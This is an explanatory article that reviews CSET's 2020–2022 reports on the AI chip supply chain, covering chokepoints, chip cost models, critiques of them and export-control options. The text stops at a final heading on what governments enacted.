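# CSET's Semiconductor Supply-Chain Reports on AI Chips (2020–2022)

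## The 2021 map of the chip supply chain

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a policy research group at Georgetown University in Washington, D.C. Between 2020 and 2022, its researchers published a series of reports on who can make the computer chips that artificial intelligence runs on. In broad terms, they argued that advanced AI depends on the newest chips, and that the United States and its allies control the machines, software and materials needed to make them. They concluded that governments should restrict China's access to those inputs and pay to rebuild chip factories at home. The main authors were Saif Khan, Alexander Mann, Dahlia Peterson and Will Hunt.

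Khan and Mann published *AI Chips: What They Are and Why They Matter* in April 2020, and Khan followed it in October with a survey of American export rules, *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China*. In January 2021 CSET published both *The Semiconductor Supply Chain*, in which Khan, Mann and Peterson mapped who makes what, and *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, in which Khan set out what governments should do in response. Later that year Hunt, Khan and Peterson examined Chinese toolmakers in *China's Progress in Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*. *No Permits, No Fabs* (October 2021), a paper by Hunt on factory subsidies (2022) and *Preserving the Chokepoints* (May 2022) dealt mostly with production inside the United States. The facts in the 2021 policy papers come from the map in *The Semiconductor Supply Chain*.

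### How a chip is made

A chip is a flat piece of silicon or similar material that carries electrical circuits, made up of tiny switches called transistors and the wires between them. A modern chip has billions of transistors. Logic chips calculate and memory chips store data. The two main kinds of memory are DRAM, which loses its contents when the power goes off, and NAND flash, which keeps them. CSET uses "AI chips" to mean three kinds of logic chip: graphics processors (GPUs), chips that a user can reprogram after purchase (FPGAs), and custom chips specialised for AI calculations (ASICs).

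Chipmakers name each generation of their technology, or "node", in nanometres (nm), and each new node fits roughly twice as many transistors into the same area as the last. In 2020 the newest node in mass production, the "leading edge", was 5 nm. AI developers want chips made at or near the leading edge, mainly because chips from older nodes cost too much to run.

Chip production starts with design. Engineers specify what the chip must do, plan how its components connect, turn that plan into a physical layout and check that it will work. Until the 1970s they drew all this by hand. Now they use electronic design automation (EDA) software and license ready-made design blocks, known as core IP, from firms such as Arm in Britain.

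Fabrication happens in a factory called a fab. A furnace grows a cylinder of silicon, which a wafer maker slices into thin discs, or wafers. The fab then builds transistors in the silicon and metal wiring in insulating layers above it, one layer at a time:

1. A deposition tool lays a thin film of material on the wafer.
2. Another tool coats the film with photoresist, a chemical that reacts to light.
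3. A lithography machine shines light through a photomask, a transparent plate bearing the circuit pattern, and the light dissolves parts of the photoresist to match.
4. An etching tool carves the pattern into the film below, and cleaning tools take off the debris and the leftover photoresist. (For some layers an ion implanter embeds atoms in the material instead.)
5. A polishing tool flattens the surface so that the next layer can go on top.

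A chip may have dozens of layers. Process-control tools inspect the wafer throughout production, which has to happen in a clean room because dust can interfere with it. The industry calls all these machines semiconductor manufacturing equipment, or SME.

Fabrication produces a wafer with dozens of chips in a grid. In the last stage, assembly, testing and packaging (ATP), workers and machines cut the wafer into separate chips, mount each chip on a frame with wires that connect it to external devices, seal it in a protective case and test it.

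A firm that does all three stages, as Intel traditionally has, is called an integrated device manufacturer. Alternatively, a "fabless" firm such as Nvidia designs and sells the chip, a "foundry" such as Taiwan's TSMC fabricates it, and an outside assembly firm packages it. Memory makers all follow the integrated model because memory design is hard to separate from fabrication.

### Turning sales into national shares

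Khan and colleagues weight each segment of the chain by its share of the total value of the world's semiconductors. They then multiply each country's share of each segment by that segment's weight and add the results to get a single percentage for the country.

| Segment | Share of value | US | South Korea | Japan | Taiwan | Europe | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | 38.4% | 33% | 22% | 10% | 19% | 8% | 7% |
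| Design | 29.8% | 47% | 19% | 10% | 6% | 10% | 5% |
| Fab tools | 14.9% | 44% | 2% | 29% | <1% | 23% | 1% |
| ATP | 9.6% | 28% | 13% | 7% | 29% | 5% | 14% |
| Wafers | 2.5% | 0% | 10% | 56% | 16% | 14% | 4% |
| ATP tools | 2.4% | 23% | 9% | 44% | 3% | 6% | 9% |
| EDA | 1.5% | 96% | <1% | 3% | 0% | 0% | <1% |
| Core IP | 0.9% | 52% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 43% | 2% |
| **Total** | **100%** | **39%** | **16%** | **14%** | **12%** | **11%** | **6%** |

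Taiwan's share, for example, is the sum of its contributions from each segment. Fabrication contributes 38.4 × 0.19, or 7.3 points, ATP 9.6 × 0.29, or 2.8, and design 29.8 × 0.06, or 1.8. Wafers add 0.4 and the remaining segments about 0.1, for a total of 12.4, rounded to 12 in the table. The same calculation gives 39 percent for the United States, 53 percent for the four allied columns together, and 6 percent for China.

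The weights are harder to work out and require some guessing. In 2019 the industry sold $444.5 billion of semiconductors. Fabless firms paid foundries about $59.5 billion to make chips that they sold for $106.6 billion, so fabrication made up roughly 56% of the sale price. Integrated firms don't publish this split. Khan and colleagues assume the same percentage applies to those firms' $337.9 billion of sales, which brings total fabrication to $248.1 billion. They estimate ATP at $53.4 billion by scaling up the revenue of outside assembly firms. The remaining $143.0 billion counts as design. They then subtract what firms in each step spent on software, machines and wafers, and list those inputs as separate segments.

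This is a reasonable way to get a number where none exists, but the figure for design is whatever remains after the other two steps are subtracted, so it includes any error in those steps as well as the profit margin of a firm like Nvidia. The country shares for design, fabrication and ATP are also uncertain. Integrated firms do not report revenue by step, so these shares are CSET's own estimates. Because the three segments carry 78 percent of the total weight, the 39 percent figure is best read as somewhere under half.

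More importantly, Taiwan's 19 percent share of fabrication understates its role in advanced chips, because the figure covers every type of semiconductor, including memory and the simple components in cars and household appliances. In logic foundry work, the business that makes Nvidia's chips, TSMC alone had 54 percent of the market, and more at the leading edge. (Analysts now commonly put TSMC at around 90 percent of the world's advanced capacity, a figure the research group Epoch AI uses in its own estimates.) Taiwan thus had only an eighth of the supply chain's value but was home to the one company that most designers of advanced chips could not replace. This concentration later drove much of the case for American fabs.

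The distortion is worse for small segments. In 2019 the Dutch firm ASML sold $3.1 billion of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, about 0.7 percent of the industry's value. ASML was the only company that made them, and chipmakers needed them to mass-produce 5 nm chips.

### Chokepoints

Value shares are therefore a poor guide to dependence. To show dependence, Khan and colleagues use a colour-coded chart that rates China's capabilities in each segment and in dozens of items within the segments, down to single kinds of machine. Green means internationally competitive, yellow means moderate capabilities, orange means low and red means minimal or none. They call the orange and red items chokepoints, meaning that advanced chipmaking requires them and only the United States and its allies produce them.

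Not all of these chokepoints matter much. According to an endnote, a robust chokepoint should be an expensive physical item that is hard to steal or copy. Making it should take know-how that people carry in their heads, and it should have few suppliers, preferably because high capital costs and economies of scale keep newcomers out. The lasers that mark wafers with identifiers fail most of these tests. Only American firms made them, but the world market in 2019 was $500,000 and China could readily have built its own.

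Lithography passes all of them, and Khan and colleagues rank it first. Only ASML makes EUV scanners, which have about 100,000 parts each and print with 13.5 nm light. ASML and Japan's Nikon make the previous generation, argon fluoride (ArF) immersion scanners, which use 193 nm light. Only these two types of scanner can mass-produce chips from 28 nm down to 7 nm, and only EUV scanners can go below 7 nm. China's main contender, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, had reportedly built a 90 nm machine and was promising a 28 nm immersion scanner by 2021 or 2022, but even Chinese fabs were not using the 90 nm machine for mass production.

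The rest of SME comes next, but China's weakness there varied by type of tool. China was weak in process control, testers for advanced chips, wafer handling, advanced deposition, some ion implanters, and atomic layer etching, which shapes the smallest features. It was strong in ordinary dry etching. The Chinese firm AMEC sold etching tools for TSMC's 7 and 5 nm lines, and the US government had already removed such tools from its export control list in 2016.

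The remaining chokepoints include a mixed bag of inputs:

- **EDA software.** Only American firms offered the full set of tools for a leading-edge design. Part of their advantage was access: Intel, Samsung and TSMC showed them each new manufacturing process early, and Chinese rivals got the details late or incomplete. China's own EDA firms employed about 300 engineers, against more than 5,000 at the American firm Synopsys.
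- **Core IP.** Ninety-five percent of Chinese chips contained designs licensed from Arm. Khan and colleagues thought this one might loosen over some years, because open-source alternatives such as RISC-V exist.
- **Photoresists.** Japanese firms held 90 percent of the market. Each photoresist suits one kind of light source, and the best Chinese product on sale worked only for nodes of 150 nm and above.

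The chart also lists leading-edge logic fabs as a chokepoint. SMIC, China's most advanced foundry, could process 6,000 wafers a month at 14 nm, or 0.2 percent of world capacity at 16 nm and below.

The definition covers only what China must import. Yet the same paper reports that China mined or refined 95.7 percent of the world's low-grade gallium and 83.6 percent of its tungsten, and it calls ATP "arguably a supply chain vulnerability for the United States". The value table has no row for raw materials. To see where each country could hurt the other, a reader would need a second chart with the colours assigned from China's point of view.

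### How far to trust the map

The data are from 2019, or 2018 for ATP, which matters because the industry moves to a new node every couple of years. The map also assigns every sale to the country where the firm has its headquarters. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that this may not fully capture a country's position, and the effect is large. Foreign companies ran the most advanced fabs in China and earned more there than the Chinese chipmakers did, but all of their revenue counts for South Korea, Taiwan or the United States. The same rule helps China in assembly tools, where much of its strength comes from one Hong Kong company, ASM Pacific.

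A company's headquarters is a sensible first guess at which government can order it to stop selling, but estimating what the world would lose in an earthquake or a blockade requires knowing where production is located. For fab capacity, the paper also gives a breakdown by location.

The colours are harder to defend. They rest on CSET's own analysis, with no published scoring rule, so another analyst could not reproduce them. They seem to track the best technology that a Chinese firm has shown or announced. They clearly do not follow sales, since China gets "high" for dry etching with a market share of 3 percent or less in the main categories, and "moderate" for DRAM with less than 1 percent. The evidence for the technology is often the firm's own word (the text repeatedly uses "purportedly"), so the ratings probably overstate China's capability in places. A yellow or green square can also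 stand for a product that nobody has managed to make in volume.

### Memory: right about DRAM, wrong about the memory AI uses

Two of the paper's judgements are specific enough to check against what happened. One is that memory chip design was "unlikely to remain a major chokepoint for China". According to the paper, memory chips are more of a commodity than logic chips and easier to produce, and their makers compete mostly on price, which Chinese firms are good at. Patents were the larger barrier, but Chinese firms were acquiring licences. ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) was building enough capacity to make 3 percent of the world's DRAM.

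For ordinary DRAM this was right, and if anything too cautious. CXMT took 10 percent of world DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to TechNode's *ChangXin Memory reaches 10% of global DRAM market in Q2* (2026). *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장* (박, 2026) reports figures from the research firm Counterpoint that put its share at 9 percent in the third quarter, up from 5 percent a year earlier. That leaves CXMT fourth in the world, behind Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. These are shares of revenue during a sharp price boom, so they don't measure how many chips CXMT ships, but they are large enough to show that it is no longer shut out of the market.

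AI chips mostly use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of DRAM chips that sits beside the logic chip and exchanges data with it over thousands of tiny wires. An AI processor spends much of its time waiting for data, and HBM shortens the wait. The 2021 report's discussion of memory covers DRAM and NAND flash in general and does not treat HBM separately.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) has become the tightest constraint on Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend AI chips in 2026, and that only about 240,000 of them will use Chinese-made HBM. Half, or 750,000, will use slower memory. Most of the rest will use HBM that Chinese firms stockpiled before US controls ended the trade in December 2024, or that smugglers brought in afterwards. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, its output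 of computing power could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

CXMT is trying to fill the gap. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that it plans to start producing HBM3E, the memory used in Nvidia's B300 processor, even though as little as 20 percent of what it makes is usable (*China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, 2026). Popa's *CXMT to start AI memory production* (2026) puts the usable share at 20 to 30 percent, compared with about 70 percent at SK Hynix.

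The 2021 sentence relied on the argument that memory is comparatively easy to produce, which was false for HBM. Its wording could still be defended, because it refers to memory *design* and CXMT's difficulty is with manufacture. The shortage may ease. In Epoch AI's model, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei can get from domestic suppliers in 2026, and 11 times as much in 2028. That still leaves China several years short of a component that the map had largely ruled out as an obstacle.

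### Packaging: right, and more than its authors claimed

The second judgement concerns packaging, historically a cheap, labour-intensive stage of chipmaking that firms sent to developing countries. Khan and colleagues noted that packaging "has increasingly become a bottleneck on chip performance". Chipmakers had kept shrinking the transistors in logic and memory chips, but the connections between chips, which depend on the package, had improved much more slowly, so chips could calculate faster than they could exchange data.

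TSMC's answer is CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), which places the logic chip and the stacks of HBM side by side on an interposer, a thin slice of silicon with very dense wiring. Nearly all high-end AI chips now depend on it. The paper's technical diagnosis was sound, but it did not predict that packaging would also limit how many AI chips the world could make. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) documents that packaging was the main bottleneck from late 2024 to early 2025, when Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon took nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output. TSMC then expanded production, and HBM became the scarcer of the two. Epoch AI uses analysts' figures of 13,000 to 16,000 CoWoS wafers a month at the end of 2023, 65,000 to 75,000 two years later, and 90,000 to 110,000 by the end of 2026.

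Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 those four companies used more than 90 percent of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic production. A company that needs more logic wafers can outbid a phone maker for them, but CoWoS and HBM have few other buyers to outbid, so getting more of either requires new capacity. Costs have also shifted. According to Epoch AI, at the end of 2025 memory made up 63 percent of designers' spending on AI chip components, packaging 15 percent, and the logic chip, the main focus of the 2021 paper, 13 percent.

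This fits poorly with the chart, which shows ATP as one of China's best segments. The high rating suits conventional packaging by outside assembly houses, where Chinese firms had 21 percent of the market. For packaging done in-house by foundries and integrated firms, including CoWoS, the paper's table lists Chinese capabilities as "minimal". Khan and colleagues grouped both under one heading with "the lowest barriers to entry", which made CoWoS look easier than it is.

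Huawei plans to quadruple the performance of its Ascend chips by late 2028, but SMIC's next process will fit only about 20 percent more transistors into the same area. Epoch AI concludes that most of the gain must come from making the chips larger or putting more of them in each package, and that the plan depends heavily on whether Huawei's packaging partners can build such packages without ruining too many.

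## The 2020 report on why AI needs leading-edge chips

The supply-chain map matters for AI only if AI developers need chips from the newest nodes. Nine months earlier, Khan and Mann had argued in *AI Chips: What They Are and Why They Matter* that developers do need them.

Khan and Mann began with the US government's wish to control the spread of AI. General-purpose software, algorithms and datasets are poor targets for control because people can copy them so easily, so hardware was the remaining option. According to the summary CSET published with the report, training a leading system could already take a month of computing and cost $100 million. Khan and Mann then had to show that a developer without access to the best chips could not simply buy more ordinary or older ones.

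### Why specialised chips win

From the 1960s to the 2010s, engineers doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, a trend known as Moore's Law. During that period, specialized chips struggled to compete with general-purpose processors (CPUs). A firm that designed a chip for one task had to recover the design cost from a small number of sales before newer CPUs caught up.

By 2020 each new node took longer and cost more. Leiphone's *The total cost of a TSMC 5nm chip exceeds 2,900 yuan?* (2020), a Chinese press account of the report, puts annual cost growth at 11 percent for chipmaking machines and 24 percent for chip design, in a market growing at 7 percent. CPUs improved more slowly as a result, so makers of specialised chips had longer to recoup their costs. Demand for AI also gave them more buyers.

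AI chips have an advantage over CPUs because the arithmetic in neural networks is mostly multiplications and additions that don't depend on one another. An AI chip does thousands of these calculations at once, whereas a CPU works through its instructions largely in sequence. An AI chip can also use less precise numbers, which need fewer transistors to process, because neural networks tolerate some rounding. It also keeps data close to the circuits that use it, which reduces the time spent fetching from memory.

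Khan and Mann estimated that AI chips are tens to thousands of times as efficient as CPUs. They wrote that a thousandfold gain equals 26 years of CPU improvement. A gain of that size takes about ten doublings, and the figure assumes the slower pace since 2000, with CPU efficiency doubling every 2.6 years.

In *Why AI Chips Matter*, a short companion brief, Khan (2020) estimated that chips from state-of-the-art nodes are at least 10 times as cost-effective as similar chips from old nodes over a three-year life. For training AI systems, specialised design multiplies this advantage by 10 to 1,000, giving a combined advantage of 100 to 10,000 times. Khan counted nodes of 16 nm and below as state of the art, and only 8.5 percent of the world's fab capacity could produce chips at those nodes.

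Taken at face value, these numbers imply that design matters at least as much as manufacturing, and possibly far more. This is a problem for a policy aimed at factories, because a country shut out of new fabs can still design specialised chips and make them on an older process.

### What a chip costs to make

The factor of 10 for newer nodes comes from a cost model. Khan and Mann started from Nvidia's P100, a 16 nm GPU with 15.3 billion transistors on 610 square millimetres of silicon. They imagined a 5 nm chip of the same size, which would hold 90.7 billion transistors, and estimated what that many transistors would cost at each older node.

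Dividing the price of a wafer by the price of a chip gives the number of chips per wafer:

- 5 nm: $16,988 ÷ $238 = 71 chips
- 7 nm: $9,346 ÷ $233 = 40 chips
- 16/12 nm: $3,984 ÷ $331 = 12 chips

A 16/12 nm wafer costs less than a quarter as much as a 5 nm wafer, but it yields only a sixth as many chips because the same transistors take up six times the area. Each chip therefore costs more at 16/12 nm than at 5 nm.

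No fab could make the 16 nm version in one piece, because it would cover about 3,600 square millimetres and a lithography machine can expose only roughly 830 at a time. A buyer would have to connect six P100-sized chips, each with its own package and memory. The model includes little of the cost of doing this, so it understates the cost of using older nodes.

Leiphone reports that a 5 nm chip costs $426 in total: $238 for the foundry, $108 for design, and $80 for assembly and testing. The 7 nm chip costs $421, so on production cost alone, a buyer in 2020 had no reason to prefer the newest node.

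### What it costs to run

The difference comes from electricity. Smaller transistors use less energy for each calculation, and an AI chip in a data centre runs for most of its life. The table gives Khan and Mann's figures for production and electricity, and the total for three years of use.

| Node | Production cost | Electricity per year | Three-year total | Relative to 5 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
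| 65 nm | $2,298 | $7,733 | $25,497 | 25.3 |
| 40 nm | $1,152 | $3,867 | $12,753 | 12.7 |
| 28 nm | $740 | $2,320 | $7,700 | 7.6 |
| 20 nm | $652 | $1,554 | $5,314 | 5.3 |
| 16/12 nm | $577 | $622 | $2,443 | 2.4 |
| 7 nm | $421 | $242 | $1,147 | 1.1 |
| 5 nm | $426 | $194 | $1,008 | 1.0 |

Electricity accounts for 58 percent of the total at 5 nm and 91 percent at 65 nm. The energy figures agree fairly well with TSMC's annual report for 2024. In that report, a 16/12 nm chip uses 3.2 times as much power as a 5 nm chip, the same ratio as in the table, and a 28 nm chip uses about 14 times as much, compared with 12 in the table. This is weak confirmation, because the CSET report relied on TSMC's claims about each node.

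*Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan, 2021) used the same kind of multiple to compare thresholds for export controls. If governments blocked China from getting chips at 16 nm and below, the most advanced chips it could still get would cost 5 times as much as 5 nm chips. The multiple would be 13 with a 28 nm threshold and 25 with a 45 nm threshold. These match the table's figures for 20, 40 and 65 nm, the most advanced node still available under each threshold.

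The claim that older chips cost "at least 10 times" as much is true only for chips of 40 nm or older. A 28 nm chip costs 7.6 times as much as a 5 nm one, and a 16/12 nm chip costs 2.4 times as much. The 16/12 nm figure matters most for China because SMIC already had a little 14 nm capacity.

The larger problem is that electricity is a much smaller part of what AI developers pay than the model implies. The model values a chip at its production cost, $426, while Epoch AI puts the price of Nvidia's H100, a 5 nm-class chip, at $26,000 in 2025. Most of the gap is Nvidia's profit, though the H100 also includes expensive memory that the model leaves out.

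According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Colossus, the largest AI supercomputer in March 2025, had about $7 billion of hardware and needed 300 megawatts of power. At an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, running it at full power for three years would cost about $630 million in electricity, or 9 percent of the hardware cost. The equivalent figure in Khan and Mann's 5 nm case is 137 percent. Epoch AI's *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* also puts energy at only a small fraction of the cost of computation.

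If Colossus used 40 nm chips, with 20 times the electricity bill and the same hardware bill, its three-year cost would be about 2.6 times as high, compared with the nearly 13 times that the model predicts. With 16/12 nm chips, the cost would rise by less than a fifth. In practice the hardware bill would rise too, because the operator would need several times as many chips, along with the packaging, memory and halls for them. Old nodes are still a serious handicap, but mainly because they require more hardware, which the model mostly leaves out.

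Khan and Mann have a partial defence. A Chinese firm with state backing might get domestic chips at close to the cost of production, which would make electricity a larger share of its budget. Power can also run short even where it is cheap. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projects that the leading machine of June 2030 will need 9 gigawatts, the output of nine nuclear reactors. If its chips used three times as much energy for the same computation, it would need 27 gigawatts.

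### The dispute over wafer prices

TSMC does not publish its prices, so journalists eagerly reported CSET's figure of $16,988 per wafer. In *Leading Edge Foundry Wafer Prices* (2020), Scotten Jones objected to how CSET had arrived at it. Jones ran IC Knowledge, a company that sells cost models to chipmakers and their suppliers, so he had both expertise and a commercial interest in the subject.

Khan and Mann estimated how much TSMC invested in its fabs per wafer of yearly capacity and fitted a trend line to the results. They assumed that the fabs lose 25.29 percent of their remaining value each year. Because depreciation averaged about 25 percent of TSMC's revenue from 2004 to 2018, they multiplied the annual loss by roughly four to get a price per wafer. For 5 nm, an investment of $16,746 gives an annual loss of $4,235 and a price of $16,988.

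Jones found fault with each step. He wrote that announced investments are often aspirational and that TSMC equips a fab over several years, sometimes while ramping up more than one node. He said the depreciation rate "makes no sense" because TSMC writes off equipment in equal parts over five years and buildings over ten, so even a brand-new 5 nm fab depreciates by less than 20 percent a year. Depreciation is also not a constant share of the price. TSMC's costs fall by more than half once the machines are fully depreciated, but it keeps much of the saving, so its margins are higher on old nodes than on new ones. He concluded that CSET's prices were too low at 90 nm and too high at 5 nm, though not by an order of magnitude.

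He was probably right about the accounting, but his correction strengthens Khan and Mann's argument. If new wafers are cheaper than they thought and old wafers more expensive, the gap between old and new chips widens. The effect is small, though. Using 20 percent instead of 25.29 percent lowers the cost of a 5 nm wafer to about $13,400, which takes $50 off a three-year cost of $1,008.

CSET's wafer prices have held up reasonably well. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC could charge up to $45,000 for 1.6nm wafers* lists rumoured prices of $16,000 at 5 nm (CSET's figure was $16,988), $10,000 at 7 nm ($9,346) and $6,000 at 10 nm ($5,992). This is weak evidence, because the prices are rumours and some may come from CSET's own widely quoted numbers.

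In the model, the foundry's price for the same transistors falls by almost half between 28 nm and 5 nm, but Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* reproduces a graph from Milind Shah, a Google engineer, in which the cost per transistor has been flat or rising since 28 nm. If Shah is right, the 28 nm multiple drops from 7.6 to about 7.4. Electricity costs again far outweigh the correction, so the assumption about electricity deserves more scrutiny than the wafer prices have had.

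### A 12 nm chip against Nvidia's best

*Defying Moore*, a study in *Communications of the ACM*, makes a more fundamental challenge by arguing that good design can make up for an old node. It tests the idea in two ways.

The 2020 report first models how much faster a chip becomes when a manufacturer moves the same design from 12 nm to 3 nm. The gain depends on whether an operation is limited by arithmetic speed, limited by memory bandwidth, or too small or irregular to use the chip fully. In the model, the smaller node makes arithmetic 14.5 times as fast, because 6.7 times as many circuits fit in the same area and each runs 2.2 times as fast. It does not improve memory bandwidth, since designers can attach the same memory to an older chip. For small or irregular operations, the gain is about 2.6 times if it grows with the square root of the added circuitry.

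For a large language model, the researchers assume that 64 percent of the time goes on arithmetic, 26 percent on memory and 10 percent on the rest:

speedup = 1 ÷ (0.64/14.5 + 0.26/1 + 0.10/2.6) = 2.9

Even infinitely fast arithmetic would not help much more, because the 26 percent spent on memory would remain. The gain is 2.6 times from 12 nm to 5 nm, but only 1.45 times from 7 nm to 3 nm.

The 2.9 is not a true ceiling, however, because it depends on the 64 percent, and the study measured higher percentages on Nvidia's V100, a 12 nm chip. The same formula gives a speedup of 3.2 for BERT, an early language model that spent 72 percent of its time on arithmetic and 25 percent on memory, and about 4.5 for a speech-recognition model.

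The study conflicts with Khan and Mann less than its title suggests. Their table puts the cost of a 16/12 nm chip at 2.4 times that of a 5 nm chip. The study measures speed per chip and they measure cost, so the similarity between the results is partly coincidence, but neither calculation supports a tenfold disadvantage at 12 nm.

For the second test, the researchers designed a 12 nm chip, Galileo, and simulated it on a standard set of AI tasks. Galileo drops features that a GPU needs for other work and moves data directly to the circuits about to use it, so those circuits spend less time idle. One version has about the same peak computing power as Nvidia's 7 nm A100 but uses 498 square millimetres of silicon, compared with more than 800 for the A100. In simulation, it ran AI models 2.5 times as fast as the A100 and trained them 2.2 times as fast. A larger version ran models 1.4 times as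 fast as the 5 nm H100 and trained them 1.1 times as fast, with at least three times the energy efficiency.

The comparison is between simulations of a chip that nobody has built and results from real Nvidia hardware with working software. The researchers call software a significant hurdle. The larger Galileo also did worse than the H100 at training BERT, the task in the set most like a modern language model. They attribute this to the H100's automatic use of 8-bit numbers, a design feature that Galileo could also include.

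The study also covers only training on a single machine. It treats communication between machines as a separate problem, and cites a finding that perfect communication would speed up training by 10 to 40 percent. But developers train frontier models on many thousands of chips, and the larger Galileo has 32 gigabytes of memory, compared with the H100's 80. A model that filled the memory of 1,000 H100s would need 2,500 Galileos and the extra links to connect them.

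Specialised designs can also be made at newer nodes. A firm with access to TSMC could build Galileo at 3 nm and get the 2.9-fold gain as well. Specialisation might make a 12 nm chip good enough for much useful work, but it would not let a country match rivals that have both specialised designs and leading-edge nodes.

### Price and performance since 2023

According to Epoch AI, the computing performance that a dollar spent on AI chips bought rose by about 49 percent a year after inflation between early 2023 and the end of 2025, doubling every 1.7 years. It barely rose until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The computing that large AI models require grows faster, doubling every 6 to 10 months according to figures cited in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026).

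Khan and Mann's model uses the P100 as its base chip. By Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 and performs about 200 times as well, a 37-fold gain in performance per dollar. In the 2020 model, going from 16 nm to 5 nm puts six times as many transistors in the same area. The GB300 is made on a 5 nm-family process, so a performance gain of more than 30-fold must have come from other changes, including larger packages and circuits built for neural-network arithmetic. The 2020 report was right to stress specialisation, and its successors paid too little attention to it.

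Price also depends on who is selling. At the end of 2025, Google's TPU v6e delivered 5.9 times as much peak performance per dollar as Nvidia's H100, and Nvidia's GB300 delivered 2.3 times as much. Google buys its own chips at close to cost, while Nvidia's customers pay Nvidia's margin.

Chinese buyers have already shown that they will accept much less performance for their money. To comply with US export rules, Nvidia sold them the H20, a weakened variant of the H100 with about a third of its peak performance per dollar. Epoch AI estimates that customers spent about $12 billion on it in 2024 and another $4.4 billion in the first quarter of 2025. The H20 kept fast memory, so it runs trained models better than its peak performance suggests, and buyers who used it for that work lost less than two-thirds of the performance per dollar.

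## The 2021 plan for export controls and what governments did

In *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, Khan drew on the map of chokepoints to propose a plan for using them. He wanted China to keep importing advanced chips because exporters can refuse to sell to particular buyers, but nobody abroad could stop a Chinese fab from supplying the Chinese military. He also wanted advanced production to stay in the United States and allied democracies.

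### The decision procedure

The plan takes the form of a flowchart. Governments would first try to slow the building of Chinese fabs (goal 1) by withholding what a fab needs:

- **Lithography only (option 1A).** The Netherlands and Japan stop selling EUV and ArF immersion scanners to Chinese fabs. A fab without scanners has no reason to buy the other machines for the same production line, so the policy is simple to run.
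- **Other machines only (1B).** If the Dutch refuse, the United States and Japan withhold inspection tools, advanced ion implanters and atomic layer etching. This is harder to administer, because many of these machines work at several nodes, and Chinese toolmakers were closer to catching up.
- **Both (1C).** China could pour billions into lithography alone, but it would struggle to replace every kind of tool at once. The United States makes no scanners, so giving up sales of its own machines might also help persuade the Dutch and Japanese.
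- **Materials (2).** Allies withhold photoresists, photomasks and the machines that make photomasks. Fabs use up photoresist continually, so its loss would hurt sooner than the loss of new machines.
- **Design software for fabs (3).** A fab gives EDA firms a "process design kit", a model of its manufacturing process, so that customers can design chips for it. If American EDA firms stop accepting kits from advanced Chinese fabs, those fabs have little to make.

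If these controls failed or proved politically impossible, governments would instead try to slow Chinese chip design (goal 2). They would withhold EDA software and core IP from Chinese designers (4A and 4B) and keep the process design kits of TSMC, Samsung and Intel from Chinese EDA firms (5). Khan was wary of 4A and 4B because software is easy to pirate and American firms would lose customers.

Achieving either goal would leave China dependent on foreign suppliers. Governments would then control who gets the chips (goal 3). They could require licences for shipments from their own fabs (6A), or claim authority over chips that foreign fabs make with American tools, software or designs (6B and 6C). If China had good fabs but weak designers, governments would also control design licences (7). Option 8 would require cloud providers to check the identity and purpose of very large customers, because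 a Chinese buyer could set up a shell company and rent chips that it could not import.

### Where to draw the line

Each control needs a cut-off node. The table gives Khan's assessment of four possible nodes, with his estimate of the gross margin (sales minus the direct cost of production) that American, Japanese and Dutch toolmakers would lose.

| Cut-off | Chinese-owned capacity | Lost margin | Expected effect |
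|---|---|---|---|
| 45 nm and below | Significant | $8.2 billion | Moderate in the near term |
| 28 nm and below | Small | $6.3 billion | High in at least the near term |
| 16 nm and below | Minimal | $0.9 billion | High in the medium or long term |
| 5 nm and below | None | Minimal | High in the long term, but perhaps too narrow to matter |

He expected fabs in China to spend $13.2 billion on equipment in 2021. The three countries' firms had 94 percent of the market and a gross margin of 45 percent, so their gross profit from those sales would be $5.6 billion a year. He assumed that sales would stay depressed for two years, until new fabs elsewhere placed the orders that China no longer could. His estimate for a ban on all fab equipment was therefore $11.2 billion in lost gross profit, and he assigned each cut-off its share of that sum.

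A cut-off at an older node hurts China more, because the chips still available to it cost many times more to use. But an older cut-off also costs toolmakers more and covers machines that Chinese firms may soon build themselves. Khan called 45 nm the boldest choice, thought 28 or 16 nm more sustainable, and treated 5 nm as a last resort.

He underrated a weakness in the 16 nm option. Immersion scanners work from 45 nm down to 7 nm, so a government that permits 28 nm production but forbids 14 nm has to allow exports of the same class of scanner used for both. He thought diversion unlikely because chipmaking machines fill rooms and their makers usually help install them. He also suggested refusing licences to any firm that owned a fab below the cut-off, or inspecting its fabs. Those precautions work against moving a machine to another building, but less well against a company that buys a scanner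 for 28 nm chips and later learns to make more advanced chips with it.

### The conditions

Khan recommended these controls only if the producing countries acted together, and only on items that China could not make. When the United States restricted satellite exports on its own, American firms lost customers to foreign competitors. The plan also required officials to presume denial when a Chinese fab applied for a licence, because they typically approved such applications under case-by-case review. Under the plan, foreign-owned fabs in China could keep buying tools if they obeyed the rules on chips.

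Under the plan, finished chips would stay on sale for peaceful commercial use, but governments would refuse them to the Chinese state, supercomputing centres, human-rights violators and firms working with the military. Khan reasoned that private Chinese buyers spent hundreds of billions of dollars a year on American and allied chips, compared with $15 billion in Chinese state subsidies, and that this spending helped keep the American and allied industries ahead. The security risk seemed small to him because the US Defense Department used less than 1 percent of the world's chips, and he doubted that the Chinese military used much more.

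### What governments enacted

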